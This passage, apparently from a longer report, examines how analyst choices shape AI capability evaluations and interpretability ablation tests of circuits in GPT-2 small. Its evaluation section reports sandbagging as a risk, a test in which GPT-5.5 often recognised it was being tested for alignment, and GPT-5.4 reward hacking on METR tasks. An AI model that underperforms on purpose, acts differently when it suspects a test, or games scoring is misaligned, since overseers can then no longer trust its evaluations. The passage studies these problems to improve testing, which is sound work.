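The second premise is hard to satisfy because it requires that any model that can do the dangerous task can also pass the test. A model that cannot find flaws in software, for instance, might still get into a company's network by writing a convincing email to an employee.

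The premise about elicitation amounts to an inequality. Let $S$ be the measured score, $g$ the number of points that better elicitation would add, and $T$ the cut-off. The model is below the threshold only if

$$S + g < T$$

With a score of 35% and a cut-off of 50%, the verdict that the model is below the cut-off is right only if better elicitation would add fewer than 15 points. The testers know the score $S$ and the cut-off $T$, but they can only estimate the gain $g$ by trying harder and seeing how much the score changes. If the model had scored 65%, the verdict would not depend on $g$, because poor elicitation would only mean that the model's real ability was higher still. The score could still mislead for other reasons, such as memorised answers.

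Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify the elicitation premise for misuse, because a developer can give them more access than the public gets, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the premise for harm that a model might do by acting on its own. Testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

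OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. However, in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. This weakens the correct answers as evidence against sandbagging, since a model that suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere.

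Companies also test current models to forecast what later ones will do. They look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach, including that the dangerous ability requires the precursor and that the precursor appears far enough ahead of it in training for testers to notice in time. They argue that nobody can rigorously justify either of these two assumptions at present.

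Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the defence inadequate. They also think many of these assumptions currently lack a good defence, so a strict version of this rule would stop some developers whatever their models scored. A more permissive regulator could reply that a test can be informative even if none of its premises is certain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses automated tests in this looser way. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats them as indications of what red teaming and studies with human participants would find, and advises against drawing strong claims from them alone. Barnett and Thiergart agree that imperfect tests are worth running, but they would not let a developer rely on them as proof of safety.

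### When more effort overstates the danger

A score that specialists obtained after weeks of work on a scaffold overstates the danger from a beginner with a chat window. AISI therefore recommends imitating the kind of user being assessed, for example by taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and models. It reserves more specialised elicitation for cases where the concern is a skilled, well-funded attacker. OpenAI similarly warns that too large a budget in safeguard tests can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. To avoid inflating scores, AISI also develops its scaffolds on different tasks from those in the test.

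A scaffold only has to be built once, so a beginner who could never build a good one can still download it after somebody publishes it. AISI lists new agent frameworks among the developments that may justify testing a model again after its release. A conclusion about what beginners can do with a model therefore applies only to the tools they have at the time. Testers could defend a modest elicitation budget because it matches what beginners can do today, or a generous one because beginners may have better tools next year.

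Testers can avoid committing to a single budget by reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a person who keeps trying will spend $c/p$ on average to succeed once. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time at $50 an attempt costs $2,500 per success. A company with a cut-off at a 10% success rate would pass this agent, although a criminal gang might consider $2,500 cheap. OpenAI recommends reporting this figure alongside the success rate when testers can measure success over repeated attempts. Like pass@k, it is suited to modelling attackers who can recognise a success.

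### Measured effects of budgets and scaffolds

According to OpenAI, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% on a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model practises attacks. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. A relative gain of 59% would raise a score from 35% to 56%, past a cut-off of 50%, though the typical gain was presumably smaller. OpenAI advises testers to describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound on what the model can do.

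The scaffold can affect results as much as the budget. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves relevant information from earlier in a long task. Testing the model without compaction would make it look less dangerous than it is.

ARC-AGI-3 is a general reasoning test made up of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It does not measure any dangerous capability. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 did poorly under the official setup, but that its scores tripled when OpenAI turned on compaction and let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

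ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then ran the next model, GPT-6 Astra, under two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before acting:

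| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Changing the reasoning setting moves the score by 45 points under the standard setup and by about 3 under the adapted one. The runs with higher scores were cheaper, so spending more money does not necessarily mean better elicitation. More reasoning does not always help either, since the low setting scored half as much as no reasoning under the standard setup.

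GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Changing the setup raised its score by almost 30 points, while its best standard score was less than 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

ARC Prize now publishes both figures because the standard setup compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The adapted figure is closer to what a safety test needs, since an attacker would use whatever features were available. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% in its opening paragraph without mentioning the setup. If this had been a hacking test, where a lower score makes a model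 look safer, OpenAI would have had reason to prefer the standard setup's 62.7%.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. It measures task length by how long the task takes a human. To compare models over time, METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of scaffolds within each batch of estimates. When it changed its tasks and software, it retested models with the new ones.

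Even with a fixed scaffold, METR had to decide what counted as a success. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's results first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Excluding them makes sense when the test is meant to measure ordinary work, but the decision is harder in a cyber test because attackers also look for routes that nobody intended.

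### Choosing which version of the model to test

In the weeks before release, a company usually has several versions of a model, some with safety training and some without, and it can switch its separate filters on or off. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, shows how much these differences matter. SecureBio tested variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one test, it asked for help with evading screening.

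With the filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused these requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Every variant with the full production safeguards also refused every request. A tester therefore needed access to more than one variant to see both the weakness, which did not show in the production version, and its correction. SecureBio had little time for this testing. It got access on October 26, received the updated variants on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

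Removing a model's refusal training for a test can damage the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. An evaluator who tested only the version without safeguards, expecting it to show the most danger, would have underestimated the model in those two tests. The paper recommends testing both versions.

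### Thresholds and human comparison groups

Developers often define their thresholds by comparison with people rather than by test scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* rates both models as Critical for cybersecurity and Astra as High for AI self-improvement, in passages that ptd quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (2026). The High rating for self-improvement means the model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher an additional, highly capable research engineer, relative to 2024. No benchmark directly measures that, so somebody at the company has to judge which combination of results amounts to an extra engineer. AISI hopes eventually to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would exceed it. Preregistration takes this kind of commitment further.

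When the cut-off is a human score, it depends on which humans took the test. If biology undergraduates average 30% on the questions in the virus example, the model's 35% is below the experts' average but above the students'. A company could defend either comparison. The experts' average suits a claim about replacing an expert, but the students' average may be more relevant to a claim about helping beginners, because a model that knows more than beginners may be able to teach them. In a hypothetical example, McCaslin and colleagues use the stricter standard, counting only a score below that of science undergraduates as strong evidence that a model lacks the capability.

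AISI lists further choices, including whether participants can use the internet, how long they have, and whether they have a reason to try hard. Bored or hurried participants will lower the baseline and make the model look more dangerous.

A human baseline also depends on how it counts people who give up. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Suppose ten people try a level and six finish, in 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The median of the finishers is 35, but the median of all ten is 55 if the four who failed count as slower than everyone else. A model that needs 45 actions is then less efficient than the human baseline under ARC Prize's rule and more efficient under the other. ARC Prize chose the stricter rule, and GPT-6 Astra still used fewer actions than the baseline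 on 96% of levels in the adapted setup.

### Reporting standards and what developers leave out

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to specify what developers should publish about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They drew on feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the results, the human baseline and the interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a fuller version.

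The minimum that STREAM requires developers to report about elicitation includes how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its replies, and which tools and scaffold they used. For full credit, developers must also describe these methods in detail and give the sampling settings and the limits on time or tokens. Another criterion covers which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a capability. Full credit there requires developers to state whether they set those ranges before or after running the test. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full credit even if the test itself was poor.

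*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might grade differently. They chose three of the more detailed reports available in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, but none met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

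Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, an omission that changed how a reader would see the model. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. They disclose that their comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder version of the virology troubleshooting test than the model did.

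The single-answer format also hid a difference between two OpenAI models. OpenAI had asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to choose the one correct answer to each virology question, and both scored 59%, so a reader of its report would have seen no progress on a test of dangerous knowledge. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked the models to select every correct answer without telling them how many there were. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio had not published its recommended format at the time, and OpenAI stated in the report which format it used.

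OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 covers some of the same ground, but concentrates on agents and on tests by outside organisations. OpenAI wants each evaluator to state whether a test estimates the most a model can do, compares models, or measures the strength of safeguards, because each claim needs a different scaffold. The lists of required details differ as follows:

| Detail | McCaslin and colleagues | OpenAI |
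|---|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold, tools and token limits | Yes | Yes |
| Expected cost per success | No | Yes |
| Checks for reward hacking, memorised answers and sandbagging | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty of the score | Yes | No |
| Human comparison group | Yes | No |
| Scores that would rule a capability in or out | Yes | No |

An evaluator could follow only OpenAI's list and describe a test thoroughly without explaining how the score leads to a verdict, or follow only STREAM and report a confident verdict on a test that the model had cheated on. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That is sensible if attackers would use Codex too, but it gives OpenAI some influence over how its own models are tested.

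Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, state some of these details. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests behind the High and Critical biological thresholds and for additional tests that are only informational, so readers can see which results counted towards the verdict, as STREAM requires. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one exploratory test, in which the model predicts the outcomes of experiments. OpenAI states that the test contains 21 unpublished results from seven academics. From this number, readers can calculate that a score of about 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, before allowing for similarities between results from the same person.

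Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its final round of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. It also notes that Anthropic prioritised biological risks and did not test for chemical ones. A reassuring result on biological risks would not be evidence that chemical risks were low.

Disclosing the evaluation settings does not explain how a company got from its results to its safety verdict. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. It also argues that they do too little to elicit their models' capabilities and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that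 benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI concluded that readers had too little information to interpret the scores on the other evaluations.

### The case for withholding details

Developers have reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed account of how testers got the best results from a model could help someone misuse it, and a good scaffold is also valuable to competitors. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides information into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private.

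Under this scheme, broad methods, main findings and the study's limitations are normally public. Information about scaffolding and extra training goes to the trusted group, though the Forum reports that many experts wanted to publish it and that the Forum could not reach a consensus. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation or the general approach, such as giving the model tools.

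The argument from misuse is much stronger for working scaffolds and sets of successful prompts, which could save an attacker weeks, than for token limits, numbers of attempts or the names of reasoning settings, which would save almost no time. Yet the results from AISI and ARC Prize show that readers need this second group of details to interpret a score. SecureBio published details of this kind in an earlier assessment, naming the checkpoint it tested and the "xhigh" reasoning setting it used.

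Under the Forum's scheme, the amount of disclosure can also depend on the result. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the tests open to public scrutiny will tend to be those with reassuring results. Some experts the Forum consulted argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. Such a claim depends most heavily on adequate elicitation, and publishing the method is less hazardous if the model really lacks the capability. Some risk remains, because a method that fails to elicit a dangerous capability from one model might succeed with a later one.

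McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show an independent body, such as a government AI institute, any details too sensitive to publish, and print the body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues recommend the same for commercially valuable elicitation methods. The outside body then has to judge whether the elicitation was adequate, so readers depend on its competence and independence. SecureBio allows some redactions in its own assessments, including for protected intellectual property, but does not let developers use them to hide unfavourable findings. When it redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

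## Ablation baselines when testing an explanation of a model's internals

The tests described so far score what a model writes. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes and try to explain how it arrives at its answers. To check an explanation, they often disable parts of the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They have to replace each disabled part's output with some value, and their choice can determine whether the explanation passes.

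A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. These intermediate numbers are its activations. Layers consist mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and MLP blocks, which transform each list separately. A circuit is a subset of these parts that, according to an explanation, carries out a particular behaviour.

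The most studied circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this process to 26 of the 144 heads. These include "name movers", which copy a name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition heads", which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

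### Removing everything outside the circuit

If the explanation is right, the model should still prefer "Mary" when only the circuit is working normally. The test has three steps:

1. Run the whole model on many sentences and record how strongly it prefers the right name.
2. Run it again on the same sentences, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with a substitute value. The heads inside the circuit compute as usual from whatever reaches them.
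3. Compare the two preferences.

Replacing activations in this way is called ablation, and the substitute value is the ablation baseline. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its behaviour matches the whole model's.

Wang and colleagues measured the preference by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Logits are the numbers $z_i$ in the temperature formula, one for each possible next token. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 on these sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

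The analyst chooses what counts as "everything else" in the test. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLP blocks intact. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could not do the task. Their claim is therefore that 26 heads are enough if the MLP blocks keep working.

### What to put in place of a removed activation

| Baseline | Substitute value | What it deletes | What it can leave in place |
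|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including the part's usual level | Nothing |
| Noise | Activations from a prompt with random numbers added to key words | An uncertain amount about those words | The rest of the prompt |
| Mean | The part's average over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is the same throughout the set |
| Resample | The part's activation on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share |
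| Optimised constant | The fixed value that disturbs the model's output least | Whatever varies between prompts | Whatever is the same for all of them |

Setting a component's output to zero removes its information, but zero isn't a neutral value for the rest of the model. Suppose a head outputs 12 when the first name is right and 10 when the second is. A later part subtracts 11 and favours the first name if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. Without the head's information, the model should favour neither name. Replacing the head's output with its mean, 11, achieves this because the later part then computes 0. Replacing it with zero gives −11, which is eleven times the normal magnitude, so the model always picks the second name with great confidence. Resampling gives either 12 or 10, so the model stays confident but is right only by chance.

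Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because later parts of the model may depend on an activation's average level. Zero ablation had also given them noisy results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in a model.

Using the mean requires another choice, the reference set to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, which keep the grammar of the ordinary task sentences but remove the repeated name. Averages over the ordinary sentences would still have contained the information that one name appears twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect for itself. Wang and colleagues also averaged separately within each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

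With resampling, the choice of the other prompt determines which parts of the model the test can reveal. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Substituting activations from a prompt about the Louvre reveals the parts that deal with the landmark, while substituting activations from an Italian translation reveals the parts that deal with language. Neither replacement would reveal a part that responds the same way to the original prompt and the substitute. Because resampling leaves so much information in place, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats resampled scores as an upper bound on what a circuit could do by itself.

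Using noise means the researcher doesn't have to write a second prompt, but noise can disrupt the model in ways that ordinary text does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping one name for another. On normal sentences, GPT-2 small's name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. With a swapped name, they worked as usual and attended to the name that was now right. The two methods also identified different heads as important. In a factual recall test on the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak that seemed to show where the model processes facts was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, though they do not claim that the results from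 noise are illusory.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a substitute value can harm a model. It can delete information that the model needed, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The −11 in the example is spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

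where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the part's activation fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. A constant cannot carry anything about an individual prompt, so it deletes as much of that information as zero or the mean does. Any extra damage under those baselines must therefore come from spoofing. On the name task, the damage from removing the median part with an optimised constant was 33.0% of the damage with the mean, 17.7% of the damage with resampling, and only 11.1% of the damage with zero. By this reckoning, zero ablation would make a typical part look about nine times as important as it is.

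Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimised constant may not eliminate spoofing entirely, since every possible value might carry some information to later parts of the model. Testing a circuit also means fitting constants for many parts at once to get the best possible result, and together they might help the circuit in ways that the real model doesn't. Definitions of "optimal" also vary. Li and Janson keep the output close to the model's own, mistakes included, while *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits the constants to predict the text in the task's dataset, starting from the mean and adjusting for at most 1,000 steps.

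### Turning the outputs into a score

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by the logit difference recovered. If $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, the score on a prompt $x$ is

$$\frac{C(x)_{\text{right}} - C(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

A score of 100% means the circuit prefers the right name as strongly as the whole model does, and a higher score means its preference is stronger. If the whole model prefers the right name, a negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong one.

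The researcher then has to combine the scores from many prompts, and the order of the arithmetic matters. Here are two prompts:

| | Whole model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, so the circuit looks perfect. Averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the model has a strong preference. Here, prompt 1 counts four times as much as prompt 2, and $(4 \times 75\% + 1 \times 200\%)/5$ is 100%. The average of ratios weights every prompt equally, so a prompt on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the result. If the whole model had scored 0.01 on prompt 2, the circuit's score of 2 would have been 20,000% of the model's. Neither summary shows that the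 circuit's score was off by one point on each prompt.

Some researchers also subtract the score that remains when they ablate every part, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does. Suppose the whole model averages 4, the circuit 3, and the fully ablated model 2. The circuit recovers 75% by the simple formula but only $(3-2)/(4-2)$, or 50%, after the subtraction. The baseline then affects the result twice, through the circuit's score and the fully ablated score.

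### The 2024 test of published circuits

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation test:

| Choice | Options in earlier work |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP blocks; a head's separate inputs; heads and single neurons; learned features |
| What to ablate | A part's whole output; one connection between parts; a whole path from input to output |
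| Substitute value | Zero; noise; mean; resample |
| Token positions | All of them; only certain ones |
| Direction | Break a normal run; repair a run on an altered prompt |
| Set of parts | The circuit; everything outside it |

Multiplying the options gives 384 combinations, some of which make little sense, and the researcher still has to choose a formula for the score.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the effect of direction with a small example. Suppose that part C works only if A and B both work. Breaking either one in a normal run stops C, so both look important. On an altered prompt where both have failed, repairing only one does not restore C, so neither looks important. If C needs only one of the two, breaking either one alone has no effect, but repairing either one restores C, so both look important only when repaired.

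Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ablation method. Six took substitute values from another prompt, and the seventh, by Wang and colleagues, used averages. The six also differed from each other in other ways. Two of these six, one on how a model compares years and one on how it recalls which sport an athlete plays, differed only in whether they ablated all token positions or selected ones.

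Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference when they ablated whole heads at selected token positions, replacing their outputs with averages. Other combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and ablating all token positions gave lower scores than ablating selected ones. Ablating connections rather than whole heads raised the score, and with selected positions the median was well over 100%. This last result is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at selected positions is arguably the fairest test of their claim.

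Smaller details also affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used for each average, and it was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first. Averaging the percentages gave a much higher score than dividing the averages, which is what Wang and colleagues had done. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that with another method, Wang's team would have been less confident in their circuit and might have included different connections.

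The circuit for athletes shows that the baseline can change which score counts as failure. The model chooses between three sports, so guessing gives 33% accuracy, and the model scored about that when Miller and colleagues replaced every activation with its mean. When they resampled every activation, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about someone who played a different sport. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be worse than guessing under mean ablation but a partial success under resampling.

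### Later tests

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the baseline matters, although not for every conclusion. It scored four circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found one by hand, and search algorithms found the other three. With the fully ablated score subtracted, a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the whole model.

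| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Of the four circuits, the Edge Pruning circuit has the score furthest from 1 with averages and the score closest to 1 with resampling. The scores in the resampling column may be too favorable to the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits, because Zhang and colleagues used resampled scores to choose the sizes of those two circuits.

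A circuit can also score highly without explaining the model's mistakes. With averages as the baseline, the circuit found by hand gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. With resampling, the figures were 91.2% and 40.6%. The baseline with the lowest faithfulness score reproduced the most errors. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these sentences wrong, so failing to reproduce its errors barely lowers an average over all of them. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 more combinations of a head and a token position, error reproduction on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the sentences that the model got right fell by 0.41 points.

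Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted a circuit as better if it gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. For a task where the model has to complete a sentence with a later year, they instead counted a circuit as better if it gave a correct answer more often. On that task, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and in 53.4%, close to chance, with zero ablation. But in pairs that included the published circuit for indirect objects, the worse circuit scored higher in only 3.9% of pairs with zero ablation, compared with 33.9% with mean ablation.

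Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit was better, which gives resampled scores a built-in advantage. Part of the 53.4% may therefore reflect a disagreement between two baselines. Geng and colleagues argue that the substitutes change the conditions under which the remaining parts work, so a circuit can score well because it suits those conditions. As evidence, they restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases where the score had ranked the worse circuit higher, and the ranking reversed in 96.

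Even for a single task, it is hard to predict whether a circuit will score better with averages or with resampling. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that completes the documentation of a Python function. When they ablated connections, it did much better with averages than with resampling. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studies the same kind of task in newer models, using resampling. With averages instead, two of its circuits scored 0.00, while a third still scored 0.92.

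Some conclusions survive a change of baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five models with up to 4 billion parameters and measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks. The losses under zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. Their main finding, that removing one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as it harms that task, held with both baselines. One likely reason for the agreement is that they removed the circuit, a small share of the model, whereas a faithfulness test removes everything else. *Circuit Condensation* also reports a pattern consistent with results being more sensitive to the baseline when more connections are ablated.

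The result can depend on the baseline even when little is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the name movers fail. It scores each ranking of the heads, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on which of four baselines was used. The paper's own method, which accounts for the backup relationship, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the same baselines. A backup head does little until another head fails, so removing it alone has a small effect that the choice of baseline can easily obscure.

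Researchers usually find a circuit's parts by changing one at a time, but a faithfulness test changes many at once. Replacing a name mover head's output might affect the logit difference by a different amount once the S-inhibition head that feeds it has changed too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this by changing an S-inhibition head and then comparing two runs, one with the name mover held at its normal output and one with that output replaced. The name mover's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its criteria in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

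### When a baseline changes the question

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which baseline gives the right answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used a tiny model that researchers had compiled from a short program instead of training it. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

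One connection in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, which uses it only for the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling from another string puts back the same information and the model works as before. Judged by resampling, the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions and makes the model fail, which suggests that the connection is essential.

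An earlier paper by Conmy and colleagues used this model to grade three algorithms that search for circuits. All three used resampling or an approximation to it, but the answer key listed the connections that matter under zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues found that each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly when the key was based on resampling and all three worked on connections.

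They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For indirect objects, they recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation suits a researcher who wants to know how the model picks the right name when a name should come next. On this view, the two baselines measure different quantities, so a gap between their scores does not show that either is wrong.

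That argument is convincing for the compiled model, where the connection carries one known piece of information. It is weaker for zero ablation in a trained model. Zero ablation deletes the information that a name is due, but it may also push later parts of the model far outside their normal range, and either effect could cause a low score. A researcher interested in the broader question could instead use an average over ordinary text, where most sentences do not call for a name. That would remove the same information with less risk of disruption.

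Mean and resample ablation are harder to defend as different questions when both draw on the same three-name sentences, because they delete essentially the same information. If the rest of the model responded to a substitute activation $A$ in a linear way, $f$, they would also give the same average logit difference, since

$$\mathbb{E}[f(A)] = f(\mathbb{E}[A])$$

The gap between 0.956 and 0.644 for the circuit found by hand must then come mostly from the model's nonlinear response to the substitutes. The stated question does not determine which figure a researcher should report, so it makes sense to report both.

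Li and Janson think the optimised constant is the best baseline. They ask how well the model could do without any information about the particular prompt, and the optimised constant by definition gives the best possible performance under that condition. They also point out that it makes the circuits found by hand look good. With this baseline, the best circuit of the same size for the name task came only 29% closer to the whole model's output than the one found by hand, whereas with other baselines even smaller circuits came 84% to 85% closer. This supports their method only if the circuits found by hand are close to the best available, which is part of what a faithfulness test is meant to establish.

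Their baseline also does not settle which information counts as part of the task. In the compiled model, a researcher could fit a separate constant for each token position, which would preserve the information about position and make the disputed connection unnecessary. If the researcher instead fitted one constant for all positions, that information would be lost and the connection would be essential again.

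## How method and data choices change the circuit that is found

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but many researchers now use a program to search for circuits, and the program's settings add more analyst degrees of freedom. Two researchers who study the same behaviour in the same model can find different circuits.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

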